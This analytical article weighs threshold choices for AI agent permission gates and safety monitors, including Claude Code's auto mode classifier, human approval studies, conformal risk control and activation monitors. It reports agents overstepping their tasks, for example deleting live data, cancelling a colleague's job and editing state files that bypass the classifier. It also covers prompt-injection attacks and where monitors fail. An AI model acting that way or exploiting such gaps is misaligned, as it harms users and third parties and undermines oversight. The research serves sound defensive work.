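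The March false-block rate doesn't fill this gap, because Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. It added rules about which data the agent may share and where. It also strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, a safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These changes may have increased false blocks, but the August report gives no new false-block rate.

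*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both errors in human reviewers. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. Participants who decided on every action stopped 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their miss rate was therefore about 40%, less than half that of Anthropic's testers, and their false-block rate was about 6%.

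Several differences could explain why they did better. They read descriptions in everyday language instead of shell commands, and they made only 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, which gave them more reason to stay alert. Some of their misses were also hardly errors. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

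Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study. Another group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but stopped only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to this group. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, although it assumes the effect of fatigue rather than measuring it.

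### Time, output and harm in ordinary use

In Yan's study, people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. At eight seconds each, answering those requests would take about an hour and a half, not counting the time the agent waits when the user is away.

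OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and blocked the other 7. After those blocks, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users themselves had approved, so its false-block rate was 0.9% if the users were always right. It blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

Most of the saving in this example comes from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what actions can reach. The other 9,280 actions ran inside it and needed no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox can therefore spare users many prompts without a classifier judging each command, though someone has to configure it correctly.

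Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. These users chose the mode themselves, and developers who already delegated a lot of work had the most to gain from it. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions in parallel. Someone who works like this would probably submit many pull requests in any mode. Comparing the same developers before and after auto mode became the default would avoid much of this self-selection. Pull requests also differ in size and quality, so their number is only a rough measure of output.

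Anthropic also compared harm in the two modes, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A language model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

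These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often each mode causes harm. Suppose users run the same number of sessions in each mode, and six in each do serious harm. If the monitoring flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including the six harmful ones in each mode, the percentages are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes cause serious harm equally often.

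Users may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. One of Vorwerck's interviewees at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand, and Anthropic recommends doing so for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions could then have a higher rate of serious harm because they involve riskier work, even if manual approval were safer for any given task.

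### Independent tests on harder cases

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and remove stored files. Many requests were deliberately vague. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the queue also contained similar jobs that the agent was not allowed to touch. A fixed rule determined the permitted targets for each request. A language model used these targets to label the agent's 253 actions as safe or unsafe, and agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 that the human checked.

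| How auto mode handled the action | Unsafe actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked it | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Ran unchecked as a file edit | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Both error rates are far higher than Anthropic's, mainly because the tests contain different actions. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic measured false blocks on everyday work, most of which is presumably easy to judge. Both results can be right. If one in 80 harmless commands were borderline, and the classifier blocked 32% of those and no other harmless commands, its overall false-block rate would be 0.4%.

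Unchecked file edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent could not find the usual command-line tool, it often edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode lets such edits run. In an ordinary software project, the user could reverse a mistaken edit, but in this test the files represented the state of a live system. Some real projects also keep such settings in files, so the gap matters outside the test, though probably less than one would expect from the 81%. The false-block rate may also be inflated, because the agent tended to retry blocked restarts and each attempt counted separately. Restarts make up 13 of the 22 false blocks.

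The classifier was stricter where mistakes could do more damage. Its false-block rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, while its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them. Anthropic's testers rarely stopped a dangerous command, so this would help only if confirmation requests were rare and clear enough for people to read them.

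Despite the false blocks, the agent completed slightly more tasks safely with auto mode than without checks, 42 of 128 compared with 38. It safely completed five more service restarts and one fewer file clean-up. Each request ran only once in each mode, so the difference could be chance. The test used the April 2026 version of auto mode, before the changes Anthropic described in August.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so their results concern auto mode's rules and the information it receives more than the model Anthropic uses. On 682 tasks with a risk of harm, the agent caused harm in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. It safely completed 44.0% with auto mode and 57.4% without any approval. The agent without approval ran in different software, which may account for some of the 13-point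 drop. With a rival guardrail that they ran in both programs, the agent completed about three points fewer tasks in Claude Code, which suggests that the software explains only part of the drop.

They also built 102 pairs of tasks in which the user's request and the command were identical. In each pair, the program that the command started would damage a file in one task and was harmless in the other. Auto mode blocked the command in only 3.9% of the harmless tasks, but 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

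Their own guardrail, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment, records the changes and gives the approver a short report. With the report, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and the agent can try another way. Checking a command took about three seconds, roughly as long as without the report. Caper can reverse changes only inside the isolated environment. It can't undo a sent email, for example, so it has to cut off network access during the trial run.

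## How should the threshold be set if the costs can be stated?

Even with a report as good as Caper's, an approver rarely knows whether a command will do damage. At best it has a probability of damage, and someone has to decide how high that probability may be before the filter blocks the command. Decision theory can set this threshold if one can state the cost of a false block, F, and the cost of a miss, M, in the same unit.

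Suppose an action is unsafe with probability p. Letting it run has an expected cost of pM. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because a block costs something only if the action was harmless. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

The threshold depends only on L = M/F, the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false block. The filter should block a request when its probability of being harmful exceeds 1/(1 + L), so if a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 10%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

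### A threshold for each action

Suppose a false block always takes 2 minutes of the user's time. If a coding agent tries to overwrite a file, and a mistaken overwrite would take 10 minutes to repair, the threshold is 2/(2 + 10), or 17%. If the agent tries to delete a data set that would take 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, to rebuild, the threshold is 2/(2 + 6,000), or 0.03%.

No single threshold suits both actions, because their loss ratios differ. At 17%, the filter would allow a deletion with a 10% chance of being a mistake, accepting an expected loss of 10 hours of work to save less than two minutes. At 0.03%, it would stop an overwrite with a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, using two minutes to avoid an expected loss of 0.6 seconds.

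*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies filters for documents that a language model retrieves, assumes that costs depend on the deployment and not on the document. This assumption may be reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but not for an agent whose commands range from renaming a file to wiping a disk. Sorting commands into a few classes by how long the damage would take to repair would avoid the worst mismatches between assumed and actual costs, so a designer would not need to set a cost for each command.

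The filter can also ask a person. If asking costs A and the person always decides correctly, asking has the lowest expected cost when A is below both pM and (1 − p)F. If each question takes half a minute, the filter should ask about the deletion when p is between 0.008% and 75%, and about the overwrite when p is between 5% and 75%.

People do not always decide correctly, and too many questions may make them less accurate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests and becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only 64% of all actions. The rate of decline is an assumption, so these figures are weak evidence about real reviewers. But if fatigue works anything like this, each needless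 question also raises the risk of later misses, and a rule that weighs each question separately will lead to too many questions.

### Where the base rate comes in

The formula F/(F + M) contains no base rate because p should already reflect it, but a filter's score often doesn't. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a filter for prompts and responses that compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then converts the comparison into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. If only one case in a thousand is unsafe, a score of 90% from such a filter means odds of 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.9%. That would be high enough to block the deletion but far too low to block the overwrite.

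*Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies this as the assumption that fails in its own method, because the base rate in use differs from the one in the calibration data. The method also multiplies the odds by a factor between 0.25 and 20, depending on how trustworthy the document's source is. A factor of 20 raises a probability of 1% to 17%.

If a score is not a probability at all, a designer can still look for the point on the filter's curve where the expected cost, b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × F, is lowest. Here b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. Making the filter slightly stricter lowers m and raises f. At the cheapest point on a smooth curve, the two effects cancel:

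fall in miss rate / rise in false-block rate = [(1 − b)/b] × (F/M).

Rousson and Zumbrunn state this as the slope of the ROC curve, the usual plot of correct alarms against false ones. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the right-hand side for the deletion is 999/3,000, so the designer should keep tightening as long as each extra percentage point of false blocks removes at least a third of a point of misses. For the overwrite it is 999/5, or about 200, so raising false blocks by even 0.01 points would have to remove about two points of misses to be worthwhile.

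### What the choice of auto mode's second stage implies

The same arithmetic runs backwards, from a chosen operating point to the loss ratios that would justify it. The first stage of Claude Code's auto mode has a false-block rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, while the full pipeline has 0.4% and 17%. The full pipeline is cheaper if the false blocks it avoids outweigh the misses it adds:

(1 − b) × 0.081 × F > b × 0.104 × M,

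which means

L < 0.78 × (1 − b)/b.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full pipeline is the better choice only if the loss ratio is below about 780. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit rises to about 7,800. When a false block wastes 2 minutes, these limits correspond to an average loss per miss of about 26 hours and 260 hours. The 100-hour deletion falls between them, so the better design for such deletions depends on the base rate of dangerous actions, which nobody has published.

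Anthropic says an agent usually needs a single retry after a false block. If that takes 10 seconds and no attention from the user, the limit of 780 corresponds to a loss of only 2 hours and 10 minutes per miss. Quick retries therefore favour the stricter first stage. But some agents never recover from a false block, and an agent may try another dangerous action after one is blocked, so neither F nor M is constant.

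The limit also leaves out the cost of running the filter. Gao gives an objective with a separate term for this cost but does not measure the costs of any application. The second stage runs on the roughly 8.5% of checked actions that the first stage flags. If each second-stage run delayed the agent by 10 seconds and each false block delayed it by 2 minutes, the limit would fall from 780 to about 710.

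The limit depends more on the test sets. The second stage released about five of the 52 dangerous actions, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is 4% to 21%, so the limit could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,900. For the synthetic attempts to leak data, where the second stage adds only 3.9 percentage points to the miss rate, the limit would be about 2,100.

A language-model judge has an implied loss ratio too, even if nobody gave it one. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, separately asked them for a diagnosis, and calculated which ratio of costs best explained the answers. All the models had trouble describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting different costs when told to. A developer should therefore estimate a judge's loss ratio from its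 decisions instead of asking the judge for it.

### Comparing filters when nobody agrees on a ratio

Doctors have the same difficulty in naming an exact loss ratio. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed comparing tests over a range of ratios. Their measure, *net benefit*, counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones at the exchange rate F/M. For a safety filter,

net benefit = b(1 − m) − (1 − b) × f × F/M.

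Net benefit is zero with no filter and b with a perfect filter. The *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold F/(F + M), alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses an invented study of men who may need a prostate biopsy. One man in ten has a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. At that threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0. At a threshold of 5%, biopsying everyone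 is better than using the test, with a net benefit of 0.053 compared with 0.035.

The table applies this to auto mode, for a million actions of which 1,000 are dangerous. Each entry is the number of dangerous actions caught minus the number of false blocks, converted into catches at that row's exchange rate. Having no filter always scores 0.

| Loss ratio | Full pipeline | First stage alone | Block everything | Best choice |
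|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −502 | −27,371 | −332,000 | no filter |
| 10 | 430 | −7,558 | −98,900 | full pipeline |
| 100 | 790 | 85 | −8,990 | full pipeline |
| 1,000 | 826 | 849 | 1 | first stage |
| 10,000 | 830 | 926 | 900 | first stage |
| 100,000 | 830 | 933 | 990 | block everything |

The full pipeline is best for every loss ratio between about 5 and 780, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 500 can still agree on the filter. The comparison understates the loss from blocking everything, because an agent with no permitted action left loses more than two minutes per block.

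If the plausible ratios lie on both sides of 780, choosing a threshold requires weighting them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that common scores already contain such weights. The Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally, so loss ratios above 99 receive only 1% of the weight. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range.

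Even then, the weighting can decide the result. If the loss ratio of auto mode could be anything from 400 to 4,000, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, weighting as in the Brier score slightly favours the full pipeline, while weighting as in log loss favours the first stage. Averaging net benefit directly would be misleading. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that net benefit fixes the value of a correct alarm at 1 for every threshold, so a correct alarm counts the same in every row of the table, although the harm it prevents differs.

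### Can a language model supply the probability?

The rule works only if p is roughly right. Lek and colleagues found that guardrail models' probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 13.8 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own filter. The gap near the threshold may differ from the average, but 8.8 points is over 260 times the threshold for the deletion.

Scores can rank cases correctly and still be wrong as probabilities, so good ranking doesn't make a cost-based threshold reliable. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer is told his risk is 4% and declines the biopsy. A designer with enough labelled cases can correct the scores or move the threshold, which Flores and colleagues describe as equivalent.

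A judge's probability estimate may change when the prompt mentions costs, which is a harder problem. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with four language models that reviewed 720 proposed code changes, half of which had failed an automated test. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad change and rejecting a good one cost the same. In the other, accepting a bad change cost ten times as much, and the prompt included the resulting threshold of 9.1%. The models should have given the same probability of failure in both versions because the evidence was identical.

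The table shows the results on the 400 changes in the main comparison. The loss is per pair of one good and one bad change, at the 10:1 costs, so rejecting everything has a loss of 1.

| Reviewer | Average shift in probability | Shift beyond that of a repeated prompt | Loss, reviewer decides | Loss, code decides from the equal-cost probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
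| Grok | 13.6 points | 3.8 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 16.9 points | 6.8 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT/Codex | 15.3 points | 4.9 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

Running the same prompt twice also produces most of the shift, and for DeepSeek the rest could be chance. The effect on decisions is much clearer. When given the 10:1 costs, all four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected everything. In a related test, three of them lowered their risk estimates on average, though caution would suggest raising them. Mistral often repeated the printed threshold as its probability.

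Kudum and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model only for the risk and letting ordinary code apply the costs. They tested a system that did this and also used a second model's score. With equal costs, it accepted 58% to 68% of the changes and did better than rejecting everything. At a 10:1 cost ratio, it accepted none. When half of the changes are bad, a reviewer at that ratio needs evidence strong enough to cut the odds of failure tenfold to accept a change. If only 10% were bad, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and very weak evidence would be enough.

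Small models also make mistakes in applying the rule. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six of them decisions with two stated costs. When the models answered without written reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. They also rarely detected when a cost was missing, in which case the threshold can't be calculated. Fine-tuning reduced both problems. For five of the six models, the best setup used one fine-tuned model to check that both costs were stated and another to make the decision.

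The harm from a wrong probability estimate depends on the threshold. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, define the regret of a decision as zero if it matches the decision the true probability would give, and otherwise as the distance between the true probability and the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, estimating a true risk of 1% as 15% leads to zero regret, while estimating a true risk of 18% as 22% causes a false block with a regret of two percentage points.

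In their main experiment, a language model predicted whether a simulated robot's push would succeed or cause an accident, with an accident three times as bad as a success was good. They set the threshold at 23% and then trained the model further on comparisons between possible outcomes, which made it overestimate the danger. False blocks rose from 1.7% to about 13% of decisions, and misses fell from 3.7% to zero. On a scale where a certain success is worth 100, the model scored about 3 points less per decision than one that learned from the same comparisons by a sounder method.

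Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% removed the loss, but finding that value required knowing the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. When Shi and colleagues counted an accident as nine times as bad as a success was good, the model that exaggerated danger did 5 to 6 points better than the other, but still worse than the original. This advantage did not last with more training data. Much of the original loss came from physically impossible outcomes, and without them the loss averaged less than one point.

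### Whose costs count

Rousson and Zumbrunn call the ratio of harms subjective and expect it to vary between doctors and between patients. In medicine, a missed cancer and a needless biopsy both harm the patient. With a coding agent, the user loses the two minutes to a false alarm, but a miss may hurt somebody else. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to a colleague.

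Suppose the colleague loses 10 hours to that mistake and the user spends 5 minutes apologizing. The threshold is 2/7, or 29%, if we count only the user's time, but 2/607, or 0.3%, if we count everyone's. A user who sets the filter to suit themselves would therefore accept far too much risk to others, even without any ill will.

The developer has its own costs, such as computing and damage to its reputation. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the extra text that auto mode's classifier processes, which shifted that running cost to the company. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* calls the loss ratio a "governance input", meaning that the organisation must supply it. Users could reasonably choose the ratio for their own files, while those responsible for shared systems choose it for those systems.

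People may also disagree about what counts as a miss. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions in three reviewer roles. It called 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

### Losses too large for the formula

When the possible loss is very large, the threshold becomes too low to use. If a command could destroy records that would take 10 million minutes of work to replace, and a false block wastes 2 minutes, the filter should block the command when the probability p of that loss reaches two in ten million. Showing with 95% confidence that a class of commands is safer than that would take about 15 million cases without an accident. Any estimate of p is then a guess, and that guess determines whether the filter blocks the command.

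Much smaller ratios can have a similar effect when a filter is weak or unsafe actions are common. In Turan's test, a catastrophic miss was assigned 50 times the cost of a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest total cost sent almost every action to a person. Turan points out that a lower ratio would change this result. A more ordinary mix of actions would also change it, since two thirds of the actions in the test needed approval or blocking.

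A designer can still forbid such commands or always require a second person's approval. This avoids estimating p, but it also blocks or delays harmless commands. Reducing M is often better. For example, a backup that cuts the time needed to repair the deleted data set from 100 hours to 10 minutes raises the threshold from 0.03% to 17%. At that threshold, an error of one percentage point in the judge's estimate seldom changes the decision.

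## Can a threshold be justified without stating the costs?

A designer can choose a threshold without estimating the harm from false blocks or misses, such as lost hours or deleted databases. The designer sets a limit on the rate of one kind of error, then reduces the other as far as that limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. A company might accept false blocks on at most 1% of harmless actions and choose the threshold that catches as many dangerous actions as possible. Or it might accept missing at most 1% of dangerous actions and choose the threshold with the fewest false blocks.

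### Keeping to a false-alarm budget

Gao's October 2026 study uses this approach for monitors of language-model agents. Let R₁(t) be the share of unsafe cases in which the monitor raises at least one alarm at threshold t, and R₀(t) the same share for safe cases. The problem is then to

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α,

where α is the false-alarm budget. The monitors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Gao set each threshold on one group of safe cases, with enough margin to be 95% confident of staying within budget on cases of the same kind, and then tested it on other cases.

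| What the monitor predicts | Safe cases used to set the threshold | 5% budget: false alarms / unsafe cases caught | 10% budget: false alarms / unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message is high-stakes | 69 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| The agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

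The third monitor exceeded its 10% false-alarm budget, flagging 14 of 75 safe cases. Its test used different user tasks from those used to set the threshold. If both groups had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks must have differed in some way that affected the scores. With the 5% budget, the same monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 unsafe cases, so it was nearly useless despite keeping to its budget.

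For the browser agent, 23 safe cases were too few to certify a 5% false-alarm budget with 95% confidence, which takes at least 59. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 5.1% chance of raising no alarms on 58 safe cases and a 4.9% chance on 59. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao doesn't count the absence of false alarms as a success.

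Designers also have to decide which rate to cap. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, caps the share of errors among the outputs a system releases. If a model is wrong 24% of the time and the cap is 10%, the system must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, even if it withholds only wrong ones. For a coding agent with one dangerous action in a thousand, the same cap would require no filter, because only 0.1% of the released actions would be dangerous. A cap on the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through, would still require a filter.

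### From a cap to a guarantee

*Conformal risk control* uses held-out examples to turn a cap into a statistical guarantee. Suppose a developer has 199 harmless runs and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The developer picks the strictest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (199 + 1) ≤ 5%,

which allows nine false alarms. The added 1 stands for the next, unseen run. If all 200 runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new run has a 5% chance of being among the ten most suspicious. Its chance of causing a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

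This guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold with a true rate of 7%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that an observed test rate above the cap therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee. A developer who wants more assurance can require the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to be below 5%. With 199 runs, that allows four false alarms instead of nine, so the monitor has to be more lenient and will miss more.

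The method for calculating the bound also affects which thresholds can be certified. Hoeffding's bound adds the same margin whether errors are rare or common. In Kotte's version, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, so it can't certify a 1% cap even if no errors occur. Bernstein's bound has a smaller margin when the errors vary little. A third method treats each example as a bet that the risk is below the cap, starting with a stake of 1. If the risk were at or above the cap, the stake would have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so reaching 10 certifies the threshold with 90% confidence. Kotte tested the three methods on 716 combinations of model, data set, score and cap. At strict caps, they certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations, respectively.

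In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues applied risk control to text as a language model generates it. Their monitor works as follows:

1. The language model writes the next piece of its output, such as a word, a reasoning step or a reply.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads everything so far and estimates the probability that it is safe.
3. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as this estimate falls below a threshold.

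The threshold is set on whole outputs. A safe output counts as a false alarm if any of its estimates falls below the threshold, so only its lowest estimate matters. This keeps many small error rates from adding up over a long output.

The monitor was tested on solutions to mathematical problems, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies (Anthropic Red Teaming), and on single exchanges (FineHarm). Its false-alarm rate stayed within the cap on all three. It caught nearly all harmful outputs in FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for this task, but under 80% in the red-teaming conversations. In mathematics, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complicated method that accumulates evidence over the steps caught more of them, but much later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm caps of 5% and 10% on one model.

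Schirmer and colleagues also tried capping misses instead, by setting the threshold on wrong solutions. The miss rate stayed at its cap, but strict caps caused many false alarms. False alarms were more common with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, than with a Mistral model that solves 26%. The stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, and it makes fewer of them, which leaves less data for setting the threshold.

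### What a guardrail can enforce at all

Some policies cannot be enforced by any filter that decides before each action, however good its data. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that must never let a violation through and never alter a run that complies. A gate with correct answers to all its checks can enforce a policy exactly when every violation becomes definite at some particular action and the gate has enough memory to recognise that action before it runs.

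The rule "Send nothing after the user revokes access" meets both conditions, as does a daily limit on payments to each recipient. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't meet both, because the confirmation could always come later, so a violation is never definite. The gate can't undo a payment, and if it blocks all payments, it also blocks those that would have been confirmed. Ray also proves that for sufficiently expressive rule languages, no program can always determine whether a set of rules could ever block anything. A program can always determine this for a simpler language that still covers spending limits and revoked access.

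The rule "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" has an enforceable form, but only a fallible judge can tell whether a text contains personal data. For a single decision, the Neyman–Pearson approach gives the fewest false blocks at a given miss rate of any rule with the same information. Because a block may change what the agent proposes next, Ray minimises the expected cost of blocking compliant actions over a whole run, subject to a cap on the probability that the run is unsafe. Linear programming solves this problem exactly for a small, fully specified model of the agent and its environment. Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns shields that must work for every agent.

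In Ray's example, an agent makes one proposal and, if the gate blocks it, a second one.

| Score of the first proposal | Share of runs | First proposal is a violation | Second proposal is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

Each blocked compliant action costs 1, and at most 5% of runs may end in a violation. The best gate blocks high-scoring proposals and the retries that follow them, at an average cost of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24 per run. Letting all low-scoring first proposals through would make 12% of runs unsafe. Blocking them and allowing the retries reduces this to 1.2% but adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the cost. Allowing low-scoring first proposals in 35% of runs and only the retries in the other 65% meets the 5% cap exactly, at a total cost of 0.551. A gate with one fixed threshold costs 1.137, because all retries have the same low score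 and the gate can't treat them differently based on what came before them.

The cap implies an exchange rate between task performance and safety, much as the cost limit does in safe reinforcement learning. Between caps of 1.2% and 12%, preventing one more unsafe run requires blocking 0.48 / 0.108 = 4.4 more compliant actions. Below 1.2%, it requires blocking 49. A designer who tightens the cap from 5% to 1% therefore accepts a much higher loss ratio, perhaps without noticing.

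When Ray calibrated real judges, the guarantee was often of little use. The test set from AgentDojo contained 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions, and Ray used only half of them to set the threshold. With 18 harmful examples and no misses, the lowest bound the conformal formula can give on the miss rate is 1/19, or 5.3%. Under a 5% cap on misses, all 23 judges therefore had to block everything. Under a 10% cap, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. On an easier set of 60 actions with the same cap, a small judge blocked 58% of the harmless actions and a larger one blocked 3%. The guarantee limits only misses, so how much harmless work is blocked depends on the quality of the judge.

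### When the guarantee stops holding

All these guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration cases. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tests this requirement in a simulation with six groups of data. The guarantee allowed certified thresholds to exceed their caps in up to 10% of trials. They did so in at most 1% of trials when calibration and test cases came from a random mixture of all six groups, but in 9% to 30% when the thresholds were calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three.

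Real users' prompts differ from test prompts in the same way. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a jailbreak detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At that threshold, the detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

Updating a language model can change a guardrail's false-block rate even if the prompts and the threshold stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set guardrails to a 1% false-block rate, then updated the language models whose activations they read while leaving the guardrails unchanged. The false-block rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and reached 15.1% in the worst. The guardrails still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before,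 so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the increase. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

Recalibration is harder when the right answers change than when only the scores do. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on a system that answers only when it is confident enough. After a 5% change in the right answers, new labels restored its precision to 91%, but only by roughly halving the share of cases it answered. After a 10% change, it stopped answering. Monitoring was also slow. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

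Blocking also changes the data. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. A developer cannot tell which system they have from data collected without a gate, however much they collect. Ray therefore ran an agent 949 times under each of three conditions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
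|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the 7B judge's gate stopped 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only with the gate. Ray takes these 22 as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour, although some could be due to chance if the agent's output varies from run to run.

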